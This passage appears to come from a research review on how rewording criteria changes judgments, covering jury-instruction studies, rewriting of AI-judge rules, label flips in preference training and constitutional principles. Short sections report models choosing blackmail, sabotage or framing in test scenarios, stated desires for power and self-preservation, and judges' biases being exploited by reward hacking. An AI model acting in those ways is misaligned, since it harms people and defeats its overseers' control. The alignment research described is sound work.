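The wrong answers also showed what the students had misunderstood. For example, 29 percent doubted that anyone could prove a mental state such as intent beyond a reasonable doubt. A juror who shared that doubt could never convict anyone of a crime that requires intent. Severance and Loftus added a sentence saying that such proof is possible, through direct or circumstantial evidence. They also rewrote the instruction on prior convictions. The official version let jurors consider a defendant's record when weighing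 testimony "and for no other purpose", while the new one told them outright not to use it in deciding guilt. Two legal scholars reviewed the drafts, and the researchers made further changes to satisfy them.

### What the new instructions changed

In a test with students, the error rate was 20.3 percent with the revised instructions and 24.3 percent with the official version. This difference was not statistically significant, but the students who heard the revised instructions did apply the law more accurately.

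Severance and colleagues then repeated the test with 162 former jurors and 144 people on jury duty who were waiting for a courtroom. The table shows their error rates on the multiple-choice questions and how strongly they agreed with correct applications of the law, on a scale from −3 to +3.

| Instruction | Errors, official | Errors, revised | Application, official | Application, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
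| Prior convictions | 44.5% | 36.3% | 1.15 | 1.46 |
| Intent | 36.6% | 35.1% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Reasonable doubt | 23.5% | 25.2% | 1.68 | 1.81 |
| All questions | 24.3% | 22.8% | 1.07 | 1.22 |

Only the improvements on prior convictions were statistically significant. The extra sentence about proving intent made almost no difference, perhaps because it addressed only one of several misunderstandings. If only one of the test's seven questions on intent covered this mistake, correcting it in everyone would have lowered the error rate for intent by just 4 points (29/7).

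The revised instructions seemed to help more when people could discuss them. Among those who deliberated, the error rate was 20.8 percent with the revised instructions and 25.4 percent with the official ones, although chance could explain this difference (p = 0.07).

Severance and colleagues report that the wording had no reliable effect on verdicts, but their data are too limited to support their conclusion that the revisions favor neither side. Weighted by group size, about 38 percent of people voted guilty with the official instructions and 32 percent with the revised ones. The margin of error for this difference is about 11 points, so the revised instructions could have reduced guilty votes by as much as Wisconsin's truth sentences seem to increase them. Among people on jury duty who deliberated, guilty votes fell from 22 to 8 percent. The researchers mark this difference as significant,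 but each group had only 36 people, and those who deliberated together did not reach their verdicts independently.

It is also unclear whether a good rewrite should leave verdicts unchanged, since some verdicts under the old instruction may have been wrong. The defendant in the video had a prior conviction. If some jurors misunderstood the old instruction and treated that conviction as evidence of guilt, a clearer instruction not to do so should have led to fewer guilty verdicts.

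Some of the revisions may have changed the law as jurors understood it. The official instruction on reasonable doubt required "an abiding belief in the truth of the charge", while the new one required only that jurors "believe in the truth of the charge". Dropping "abiding", which means lasting, could lower the threshold for conviction. So could the new statement that a reasonable doubt is not "vague or speculative". But the new version also added that defendants do not have to prove their innocence, which could raise the threshold. These changes could offset one another, so similar overall conviction rates do not show that each change was harmless.

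### How far judges would let the wording go

About ten state judges told Severance and colleagues that the revised instructions were still too complicated, so the researchers wrote a "supersimplified" version and tested it on a small group of students. Comprehension was no better than with the official instructions, but the students applied the rule on reasonable doubt more accurately.

The researchers then asked 435 trial judges across the country to complete a questionnaire, and 110 did. Most rated one version of each instruction. Judges rated whether the intent instruction was a legally adequate statement of the law on a scale from −2 to +2. The revised version averaged 0.77, the official one 0.48 and the supersimplified one −0.28.

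A change in meaning may explain the last rating. The official instruction defines intent as acting with the purpose of accomplishing "a result which constitutes a crime", while the supersimplified one refers to "the deliberate purpose of accomplishing a crime". People can intend a result without knowing that it is criminal, but a juror could easily read the shorter version as requiring that knowledge. The judges who responded may have been unusually interested in reform, since three-quarters of those contacted did not complete the questionnaire, but even they evidently did not always prefer the simplest text.

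Such a misreading may have affected a death penalty case in Illinois. Jurors could treat any fact as a reason to spare a defendant's life, but the standard jury instruction listed a few examples. Hans Zeisel surveyed people called for jury service in Cook County, and many thought that any other reason had to resemble the examples. According to Tiersma, a federal judge accepted this evidence in James Free's case and found it reasonably likely that Free's jury had made the same mistake. An appeals court later reversed the decision.

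Zeisel's survey found a problem with the official wording, but a survey of one wording cannot show that another would be clearer. Diamond and Levi (1996) therefore rewrote death penalty instructions and tested the new version. An obvious fix is to tell jurors that the list contains only examples and that they may consider anything else.

### Do simpler instructions guide verdicts?

Most rewrites change several things at once. In jury instructions, adding an example makes a concept easier to grasp but also makes the instruction longer. A short decision guide removes background information and also gives jurors the text in writing. Baguley, McKimmie and Masser (2017) tried to separate these effects by combining data from 75 experiments with 12,184 mock jurors, as Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* explains.

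They collected 121 instructions and coded each on five features:

- how complex its language was
- how complex its legal concepts were
- how much information it contained
- what proportion of that information was supplementary
- whether jurors received it in writing

Baguley and colleagues also coded whether each instruction mostly concerned conviction or acquittal. An instruction that listed what the prosecution must prove for murder counted as focusing on conviction. One that explained the insanity defense, or urged caution about a prosecution eyewitness, counted as focusing on acquittal. They reasoned that if jurors understood and applied their instructions, verdicts would tend to match this focus.

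Verdicts followed the focus when the legal concepts were simpler or when less supplementary information surrounded the main points. Simpler language, shorter instructions and written copies had no such association. The researchers conclude that jurors struggle mainly because legal concepts are complex, as many judges and lawyers had long argued.

This is consistent with the experiments in which plain language improved comprehension. The Charrows and Randall measured whether people could explain an instruction or answer questions about it, while Baguley and colleagues measured whether verdicts went in a particular direction. Clearer language could improve comprehension without affecting the direction of verdicts, as Elwork and colleagues found in 1977.

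But the focus of an instruction is an unreliable guide to the correct verdict. If the prosecution fails to prove one element of murder, jurors who apply the definition correctly will acquit, and their verdict will count against the instruction in this analysis. The experiments also used different trials, so the evidence may have happened to favor the expected verdict in the cases with conceptually simpler instructions. Only an experiment that varied one feature within the same case could rule this out.

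Shorter instructions were associated with harsher verdicts, whether the instruction focused on conviction or acquittal. Baguley and colleagues suggest that jurors with less to consider may feel more confident and have fewer doubts. If they are right, shortening an instruction could lower the threshold for conviction even when the remaining sentences keep their meaning. The effect would be easy to miss in a comprehension test because jurors might understand the shorter text perfectly.

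The researchers recommend decision aids that take jurors through the main issues. They also suggest special verdict forms, on which jurors record a decision about each issue, because these would require jurors to use the instructions. This is sensible, but their evidence is indirect. They excluded flowchart instructions, an obvious kind of decision aid, because they could not code the flowcharts' complexity.

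### Rewriting rules to reduce disagreement

With AI judges, a program can rewrite and test criteria in far less time than a jury study takes. He and colleagues used one model to rewrite rules and another, Qwen2.5-32B, to apply them. The judge applied each rule to the same conversation twelve times, using a different one of the twelve interpretation instructions described earlier each time. These twelve readings represented twelve reasonable interpreters, and the aim was to find a wording on which they would agree.

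The researchers chose the five rules on which the twelve readings differed most. For each rule, they collected chatbot conversations that split the readings almost evenly (an entropy of at least 0.9). They then tried two ways of rewriting the rules.

In the simpler method, the rewriting model received a rule and three disputed conversations, then produced ten candidate rewrites of the rule. The judge applied every candidate to a set of difficult conversations under all twelve readings. The program kept the candidate with the lowest average entropy and used it to start the next round. It stopped after ten rounds, or sooner if a round lowered the average by less than 0.01.

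The other method used reinforcement learning to train the rewriting model. Each rewrite received a reward for agreement and for staying close to the original text:

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

Edit distance measures how many characters have to change to turn one text into the other, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term penalizes large edits only lightly. A rewrite that lowers the average entropy by 0.1 gains 0.08, which offsets the penalty for changing another 40 percent of the text.

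The penalty also measures changes to a rule's text rather than its meaning. Inserting "not" after "must" in the 103-character rule on torture would reverse the rule but add only about 0.008 to the penalty, which a 0.01 reduction in average entropy would offset.

He and colleagues tested the rewrites on 5,000 ordinary conversations that they had not used to write or select the rewrites. For each rule, the table shows the best rewrite that passed a human check of its meaning. All five rewrites came from a model trained by reinforcement learning on all the rules together.

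| Original rule (shortened) | Rewrite (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
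| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

An entropy of 0.413 is less disagreement than it may sound. If eleven of the twelve readings give one answer and the remaining reading gives the other, the entropy is

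−(11/12) log₂(11/12) − (1/12) log₂(1/12) ≈ 0.41

The original rule on threats to humanity therefore produced about as much disagreement as an 11–1 split in every conversation. That average of 0.413 could also come from even splits in about 41 percent of conversations and unanimity in the rest. After the rewrite, the average fell to 0.033, which is equivalent to 11–1 splits in about 8 percent of conversations and unanimity in the rest.

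The improvement is large, but all twelve readings came from one model. The comparison of five models showed that other models can still disagree about a rule that one model reads consistently. The researchers do not report testing the rewritten rules on all five, so the new wordings may not make different AI judges agree more often.

### When a duty becomes a prohibition

The torture rule shows how a rewrite can make judgments more consistent by changing what the rule requires. Under the original, a response "must discourage and oppose" torture, while under the rewrite it "must not promote or condone" it. A response that says nothing about torture would therefore fail the original but satisfy the rewrite. He et al. acknowledge this difference, although they accidentally swap the original and the rewrite in their discussion.

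The following invented responses show where the two versions differ.

| Response | "Must discourage and oppose" | "Must not promote or condone" |
|---|---|---|
| Explains a spreadsheet formula | Fails if read literally, passes if read by purpose | Passes |
| Neutrally describes torture in medieval Europe | Probably fails | Probably passes |
| Condemns torture | Passes | Passes |
| Recommends torturing a prisoner | Fails | Fails |

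Most everyday conversations, like the spreadsheet example, have nothing to do with torture. Evaluators are likely to disagree about them under the original rule because it is unclear whether silence complies. Under the new rule, silence complies, so nearly every reading gives the same answer. But the neutral description of medieval torture also passes under the new rule, and it would probably have failed under the original.

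The rewrites about privacy and freedom of thought made a similar change, from a duty to respect rights to a ban on violating them. The two rules about humanity may have changed in the opposite direction. A response about spreadsheets doesn't increase threats to humanity, but it hardly prioritizes actions that reduce them, so the twelve readings might agree that it fails the new rule. Entropy cannot show whether this happened, because it is zero whether all the readings approve the response or all reject it.

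Low disagreement is not enough to show that a rewrite is good, because a rule that every response passes would produce no disagreement (an entropy of zero) and would be useless for choosing between responses. He and colleagues report how much the readings disagreed before and after each rewrite, but not how often the majority verdict changed.

The change to the torture rule may still be an improvement. Few developers would want a chatbot to denounce torture while explaining a spreadsheet, and that strange requirement arose partly because the researchers converted principles for comparing two responses into rules for judging one. A developer could reasonably prefer the prohibition, but adopting it is a policy decision. If an AI judge used the prohibition to compare a response that condemned torture with a neutral one, both would comply, and the judge would have no reason to prefer the condemnation.

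### Asking people whether the meaning survived

He and colleagues asked seven people whether each rewrite had substantially changed the meaning of the rule. Each person scored the rewrite 1 if the meaning was mostly the same, −1 if it had changed significantly, and 0 if unsure. A rewrite passed if most people gave it a 1 and the average score was above zero.

This check caught some very bad rewrites. The simpler method turned the rule on long-term risks into a requirement that every response include an "original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". The rewriting model had probably fitted the rule too closely to one of the disputed conversations it had seen. AI judges should easily agree on whether a response contains a rhyme, so selecting rewrites by agreement could favor such a rule. The song-or-rhyme rule's average score of −0.86 implies that six of the seven people thought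 the meaning had changed and the other was unsure. Of the five rewrites from this method, only the one about privacy won majority approval.

The check was less effective for subtler changes. The prohibition on promoting or condoning torture passed with an average of 0.43, although it had removed the duty to oppose torture. Since a majority approved, either two people objected, or one objected and two were unsure. Another rewrite, which required responses to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture, received a perfect score of 1. Still, He and colleagues selected the prohibition because it had the lowest entropy of the rewrites that passed.

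Annotators might have caught the change if they had been asked a more specific question. Those who checked rewritten policies for Weng and colleagues had to agree on six points, including which behavior each version covered. A rewrite that no longer required any opposition to torture should have failed that check. When annotators are asked only whether the meaning has changed substantially, each one decides which differences matter, and a majority vote can overrule the person who noticed the important one.

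It also matters when people review the rewritten criteria. In the jury research, legal scholars reviewed the new instructions before the experiment, and the researchers revised them again in response. By contrast, He and colleagues used human judgments only to accept or reject finished rewrites, so their rewriting model never learned which changes people considered unacceptable. They conclude that people need to review the rules at the end of the process, and acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent.

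Researchers could also compare the new verdicts with the original ones. A rewrite that only clarifies a rule should settle disputed cases without changing verdicts on which all twelve readings agreed. Researchers could count the unanimous verdicts that reversed and have people examine each one. If responses that had unanimously failed the old torture rule began to pass the new one, the rewrite would have changed the policy, even if most annotators thought the two sentences meant the same.

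## From reworded principles to trained models

When an AI judge labels training data, a rewording of its criteria that changes the labels can also change the behavior of the model trained on them. The number of flipped labels poorly predicts how much the behavior changes, because flips in both directions affect the model much less than flips in one direction.

### Random and directional flips

Suppose an AI judge prefers response A to response B with probability p, and each label then has a chance e of flipping, whichever way it went. The share of labels favoring A becomes

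observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

If p is 0.80 and e is 0.1, the observed share is 0.74. A still wins, as it would at any flip rate below one half, but the preference model learns a weaker preference. Such models usually represent a preference as the difference between two scores, which equals the logarithm of the odds. Here that difference shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. The developer can make up for this with roughly 1.6 times as many labels, because the observed share is a fifth closer to an even split.

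Now suppose that A is blunt but accurate, B is polite but vague, and the judge prefers A 60 percent of the time. A rewording makes the judge less tolerant of bluntness, so a fifth of the labels for A become labels for B and none change the other way. This flips 12 percent of all labels, which lowers A's share to 48 percent and makes B the winner. If the same 12 percent had flipped at random, A would have kept 57.6 percent. Collecting more labels under the new wording would only make the preference model more likely to score B higher.

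Rewording a principle can also change the training data without changing the judge's choices. Bai and colleagues used the judge's probabilities as labels, so a rewording that lowered the probability for response A from 90 to 60 percent would change the label, though the judge would still prefer A.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the AI judge votes eight times on each debate between two models, and the average becomes the reward. Averaging smooths out random variation but doesn't remove any bias caused by the wording, because all eight votes use the same instructions.

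Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the bias. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reward as a true signal plus an artifact of the judge's bias. Training favors responses with high total scores, whichever part the increase comes from. In *QUBRIC* (2026), the researchers kept the rubrics fixed and changed the judge. One judge, a Claude Sonnet model, favored longer responses, and more of the trained model's outputs reached the length limit. A rewording that made a judge favor length would presumably have the same result.

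Human inconsistency isn't necessarily random either. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the least consistent annotators from existing ratings reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some of this may reflect real differences of opinion between the removed and remaining annotators, but errors that cancelled out would not have moved the average so far.

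### How far other principles dilute a rewording

Drawing principles at random limits the damage from any one of them. If a developer rewords one of sixteen principles and 30 percent of its labels flip, the share of all labels that change is

1/16 × 0.30 ≈ 1.9 percent

That is about 3,400 of the harmlessness labels in Bai and colleagues' experiment, few enough that they might barely affect a preference model if they were scattered across all kinds of cases.

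But the other fifteen principles may be irrelevant to the cases in question. Suppose that, on requests for medical advice, they give the judge no reason to prefer either response, so each produces an even split. With the sixteenth, the judge prefers the cautious response 90 percent of the time, which brings that response's overall share to 52.5 percent. If a rewording reverses that preference, the share falls to 47.5 percent. The overall preference is weak in both cases, but its direction changes, and reinforcement learning will push the model toward whichever response scores higher.

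Rewording one principle changes a larger share of the labels when the set of principles is smaller. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) drew from only four principles for each trait they wanted to discourage, so the same rewording would have changed 7.5 percent of the labels on that trait. If all the principles share a phrase, such as an opening instruction or the word "harmful", rewording it affects every label.

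Dilution disappears when one text produces all the labels. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe such a system at Cisco, with one long document for each category of harmful content. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. Whenever a document changes, the system regenerates the classification prompts, the labeling guidelines and the test suites from it. Compared with one-paragraph definitions, these documents reduced disagreement between AI models by a factor of up to 57.

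When models agree more, fewer labels flip at random, but a drafting mistake would also move every model's labels in the same direction. Regenerated tests might not reveal the mistake because they would contain it too. Berlin and Swanda reduce this risk by having a person review each edit and rerunning the same set of conversations afterwards.

### What annotators were asked

The best evidence that the form of a question can affect a trained model comes from human labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a pet code for apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers asked one group of crowdworkers only whether each feature was present, and counted a violation if a worker said "yes" to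 any. They showed another group the code and asked whether the item violated it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group judged each item.

The questions about features led to more verdicts of violation, although the two procedures should logically give the same verdicts. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who know they are judging a violation give the benefit of the doubt, because a false accusation could hurt someone. MacCoun's model of jurors is similar, in that the threshold for conviction is higher when a wrongful conviction would be worse.

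A more mundane explanation is that people who answer three questions have three chances to make a mistake. If they wrongly reported each feature 5 percent of the time, about 14 percent of innocent items would count as violations (1 − 0.95³). However, people's verdicts did not change significantly when the researchers had them assess the features before judging the violation, which counts against this explanation. Asking about compliance with the code instead of violation also made no significant difference, so the polarity of the question was not the cause.

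The researchers then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, treating people's direct verdicts on violations as correct. Classifiers trained on the feature labels were harsher and less accurate. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20 to 40 percent label noise or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data. The two sets of labels differed by only about 10 to 20 points on average, but because the difference was mostly in one direction, it reduced accuracy as much as a larger amount of noise. For online comments, training on direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1 percent.

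Whether the harsher classifiers were wrong depends on what the developer wants. A developer who wants a code applied strictly might prefer them, but would need to know that the form of the question had made them harsher.

The layout of a task can change how people label items even when the definitions stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. In one version, both labels were on the same screen. In the others, people labeled each tweet on two successive screens, or labeled all their tweets for one category before starting on the other. People who used the single screen applied both labels least often, calling 51.6 percent of tweets offensive, compared with 54.4 to 59.0 percent in the other versions.

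Kern and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the labels from each version. The table shows the agreement between versions on offensive language as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Versions compared | Agreement between majority labels | Agreement between trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Single screen with each of the others | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.68 to 0.75 |
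| The other four with one another | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.86 to 0.90 |

The classifiers agreed with one another more than the labels did, probably because training averaged out some of the annotators' random errors. But the classifier trained on the single-screen labels still differed clearly from the other four, as one would expect if that layout had shifted the labels systematically. It was slightly less accurate, scoring 77.2 percent compared with 79.2 to 80.2 percent for the others. For hate speech, no version differed so clearly from the rest.

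### One general principle or many specific ones

Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic made an early comparison of AI labels in which only the principles differed. They wanted to know whether an instruction to do what is best for humanity could replace a list of specific prohibitions. The specific principles discouraged five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. The general list had nine principles, all about the good of humanity.

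An AI judge labeled the same pairs of responses under each list, and the researchers trained a preference model on each set of labels. The model trained on the general list was nearly as good at rejecting some of the unwanted traits. But when the trait was a stated desire for a separate identity, it preferred the harmless answer only about 60 percent of the time, perhaps because that trait has little obvious connection to the good of humanity. The general principles appeared to work only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters.

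This is evidence that the content of principles affects the preference model, but not that their phrasing does. The general list could have been used to test phrasing, because several of its principles were close to synonymous. For example, one was to choose the response that was "less existentially risky for the human race", and another was to choose the one that was "less risky for humanity in the long run". Training a separate preference model on each would have shown how much the choice between them mattered. Instead, the researchers sampled from all nine principles at random, and they acknowledge choosing the exact statements somewhat arbitrarily.

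They also trained chatbots with these preference models. One was trained on the general principles and human helpfulness labels. Crowdworkers judged it nearly as harmless as a chatbot trained on Bai and colleagues' principles, and it expressed much less desire for power. But the two preference models had learned from different questions as well as different principles, so the principles may not explain the whole difference.

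The wording of the chatbot test also caused a problem. When the researchers asked the chatbots whether they would say various statements, the chatbots trained on the general principles nearly always answered "no". Their longer answers showed that they were declining to give an opinion rather than disagreeing. As with Rugg's survey questions, a "no" could mean either opposition or no position, so the test was of little use for these models.

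### Public statements turned into principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had to reword principles on a larger scale. They asked 1,002 Americans how a chatbot should behave, and received 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. After discarding unusable statements, they selected those with broad support, merged similar ones and rewrote each in the form "Choose the response that ...". They tried to change the statements as little as possible, but some changes affected the meaning.

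For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Two responses can both meet the original standard, but the new version requires the AI judge to prefer the more respectful one, however respectful the other is. Reinforcement learning could then keep rewarding extra respect and produce a more deferential chatbot than the public had asked for. He and colleagues had the opposite problem when they turned comparative principles into rules for single responses.

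Another participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which the researchers expanded to "The AI should never sexually harass users." Read literally, the longer version no longer covers harassment of anyone else, such as a coworker a user wants to message.

Merging statements kept every idea in the list but also made repeated ideas less influential. Training draws principles at random, so an idea that appears twice has more influence than one that appears once. The principles Anthropic used for its Claude models, which Huang and colleagues chose for comparison, contain the word "harmless" six times.

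The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, with the same data, settings and random seeds. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two were equally good at language and mathematics. Raters found the Anthropic model slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the scientific consensus and the Anthropic model refused to answer.

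Over half of the public's principles encouraged good behavior, whereas Anthropic's focused more on avoiding bad behavior. Huang and colleagues connect this difference to the public model's tendency to present contentious subjects positively when the other model avoided them. But only about half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, so the lists differed in content as well as polarity. Each list was also used to train only one model. A second model trained on the same principles with a different random seed would have served as a repeat baseline, showing how much models can differ when the text stays the same.

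### Retraining after a change of text

Few studies reword a principle without changing its meaning, retrain a model and compare the results. The experiments on principles described so far changed the content as well, and so do most recent ones on rubrics. For instance, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that effective training required rubrics written for each question, but these contain different requirements from general rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a more suitable design, in which two training runs use the same optimizer and sampling settings and differ mainly in the rubric. However, it compares two kinds of rubric rather than two phrasings of the same one.

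*MetaRubric* (2026) shows why even that design might be inconclusive. Its method repeatedly revises the rubric during training in response to the model's current mistakes, changing both the criteria's wording and their weights. The researchers then retrained a model using only the final rubric.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Final rubric throughout | Rubric revised during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 8.83 | 9.04 | 13.02 |
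| MMOral-OPG | 20.59 | 21.78 | 26.35 |

The final rubric achieved only 5.0 percent of the full method's improvement on the first benchmark and 20.7 percent on the second. The same text evidently had different effects at different stages of training. A wording that works well late in training may therefore work poorly at the start, and comparing two wordings at only one stage could give the wrong answer.

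A text can also affect a model that is never shown it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where an AI could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model chose an unethical option 22 percent of the time. The researchers then generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, kept those in which the AI behaved properly, and trained the model on them, which reduced the rate only to 15 percent.

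The researchers then added a short instruction when generating the transcripts, such as one telling the AI to think carefully about its role and be open about uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only transcripts with proper behavior. The best instruction reduced the rate to about 3 percent. The instructions differed in content, so this isn't a test of equivalent rewordings. However, counting flips would have missed the effect, because the AI made the right choice in every transcript kept for training, with or without the instruction. Differences in how it explained that choice were enough to change the trained model.

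### How current principle documents enter training

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with its present constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, state that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data:

- material that teaches the document itself
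- conversations in which it might be relevant
- responses that follow it
- rankings of possible responses

Only the rankings resemble the preference labels of 2022. The announcement gives no proportions, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the effect of rewording a sentence would be diluted.

Kutasov and colleagues describe one of these processes in more detail. They divided the constitution into sections and had Claude write conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical problem. Claude then rewrote each response using the relevant section. Models trained on the results took unethical options in about 1 percent of test scenarios, compared with 19 percent when the researchers left out the rewriting. Here the wording of a section can influence every response rewritten to match it, rather than one label in sixteen.

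The same researchers also came close to testing an equivalent rewording. They wrote sets of documents about the constitution with different framings, for example that Anthropic wants Claude to have some quality or that Claude does have it. They then turned each set into conversations with much the same information and trained separate models on the documents and the conversations. With every framing, models trained on documents recalled the constitution better than those trained on conversations, but the difference on open-ended questions about values was small. The form of a text can therefore affect what a model learns even when the information hardly changes, though it may affect knowledge more than behavior.

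OpenAI's corresponding document is the Model Spec. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in 2024, a model answers prompts that include the relevant safety policy. OpenAI then trains the model on those answers with the policy removed from the prompts. During reinforcement learning, an AI judge that is given the policy scores the model's later answers. The policy's wording can therefore affect training through both the example answers and the judge's scores. OpenAI described this method for safety policies, so it is unclear from that description how the rest of the Model Spec is used in training.

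Later training may erase some of these effects. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments on a small Claude model, the benefit of documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the harm from documents portraying AI as misaligned tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. In realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on these documents had alignment scores similar to those of models trained on documents portraying AI as aligned.

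The companies used different models, documents and later training, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But if later training can erase the difference in effect between documents about good and bad AI, it would probably erase the effect of slightly rewording those documents too. The effect of rewording an AI judge's instructions is harder to erase, because the judge applies the new wording for as long as it supplies the reward.

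## Auditing a set of principles before training on it

Finding a wording effect before an AI judge has labeled any training data saves the most work. The audit below combines checks that researchers have mostly run separately. Its one example principle, "Choose the response that is less likely to cause physical harm", and the results given for it are invented.

### Choosing cases and writing versions

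The cases should resemble the ones the AI judge will label, so the developer takes prompts from real users and pairs of responses from the model it is about to train. The developer needs both clear and borderline cases. A clear case might be a user with a snakebite, where one response recommends cutting the wound open and the other recommends keeping still and calling an ambulance. A borderline case might be a user whose father has collapsed and isn't breathing. Both responses recommend calling an ambulance, but one recommends waiting for it and the other explains how to do chest compressions. Compressions can break a rib, but without them the father will probably die.

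Borderline cases are scarce. They made up only about 10 percent of the main benchmark used by Weng and colleagues, so they picked 150 ambiguous cases and 150 clear ones. A developer who does the same should reweight the results to match the share of borderline cases in real traffic. If a rewording flips 3 percent of clear cases and 15 percent of borderline ones, the overall flip rate is 9 percent in the balanced sample but 4.2 percent in traffic where one case in ten is borderline.

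The developer then writes several versions of the principle.

| Version | Wording | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Choose the response that is less likely to cause physical harm. | |
| Equivalent | Of the two responses, pick the one with the lower chance of causing physical harm. | No choices change |
| Stricter | Choose the response that is less likely to cause any physical harm, however minor. | Some choices move away from responses that risk minor injuries |
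| Laxer | Choose the response that is less likely to cause serious physical harm. | Some choices move toward those responses |
| Opposite polarity | Choose the response that is more likely to cause physical harm. | Every choice reverses |

Three people compare each version with the original, using a list of specific points such as scope and exceptions. Suppose the first draft of the equivalent version is "Choose the safer response." One of the three objects that "safer" covers harm from getting no help, while "cause" in the original may not. Because all three must agree, the draft is rejected, and the developer writes the version in the table instead.

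The AI judge should also label the cases without seeing any principle. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports such a check on a test about an AI constitution. One model answered correctly 94.2 percent of the time without seeing the constitution and 98.3 percent of the time with it. A low flip rate on cases like those would mean little, because the model gives nearly the same answers without any text.

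### Counting flips and their direction

The AI judge labels 300 pairs twice with the original principle and once with a reworded version with the same meaning. Suppose 6 choices (2 percent) flip on the exact repeat and 21 (7 percent) flip after the rewording, with 4 flipping both times. Then 17 flip only after the rewording and 2 flip only on the repeat. If the rewording had no effect, these 19 cases should divide about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand audits.

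The developer next looks at the direction of the flips. Suppose 18 of the 21 moved toward the response with less practical advice and 3 moved the other way. The net shift is 15 labels, or 5 percent, and training would push the model toward giving less practical advice. The developer also reads the cases, which is as important as counting them, and finds that 14 of the 21 flips involve medical emergencies, although emergencies make up a tenth of the sample.

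The other versions test whether the judge uses the principle. If the opposite version leaves 30 percent of the choices unchanged, the judge may be misreading the reversal or making the choices it would make without the principle. If the stricter and laxer versions flip choices in the snakebite case, the judge is reacting to words that should make no difference there.

### How many cases the audit needs

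An audit with too few cases will miss most wording effects. For two independent samples, the number of cases needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the flip rate after rewording and p₂ is the repeat baseline. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For flip rates of 7 and 2 percent, n is about 266, so 270 cases per condition is a sensible target.

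Two independent samples would require 540 different cases, but an audit can use the same cases in both conditions. What counts then is b, the share of cases that flip only after the rewording, and c, the share that flip only on the repeat:

n = [1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

If the two kinds of flip are unrelated, b is 6.9 percent, c is 1.9 percent, and the audit needs about 270 cases. If every case that flips on the repeat also flips after the rewording, b is 5 percent, c is zero, and about 155 cases are enough. The real number should lie in between, because noise tends to affect the same close cases each time. Pairing also prevents one condition from getting harder cases by chance. Three hundred variations on ten prompts do not count as 300 cases, since a judge will probably treat the variations alike.

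Testing many principles produces false alarms. With twenty harmless rewordings and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5 percent by the number of tests, so each result must be significant at the 0.25 percent level. The invented result meets this stricter limit, but an audit planned around it would need about 506 cases per condition with independent samples. A developer who only wants to choose principles for closer review could instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged principles. A false alarm at that stage leads only to an unnecessary review.

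### Swapping the AI judge and asking people

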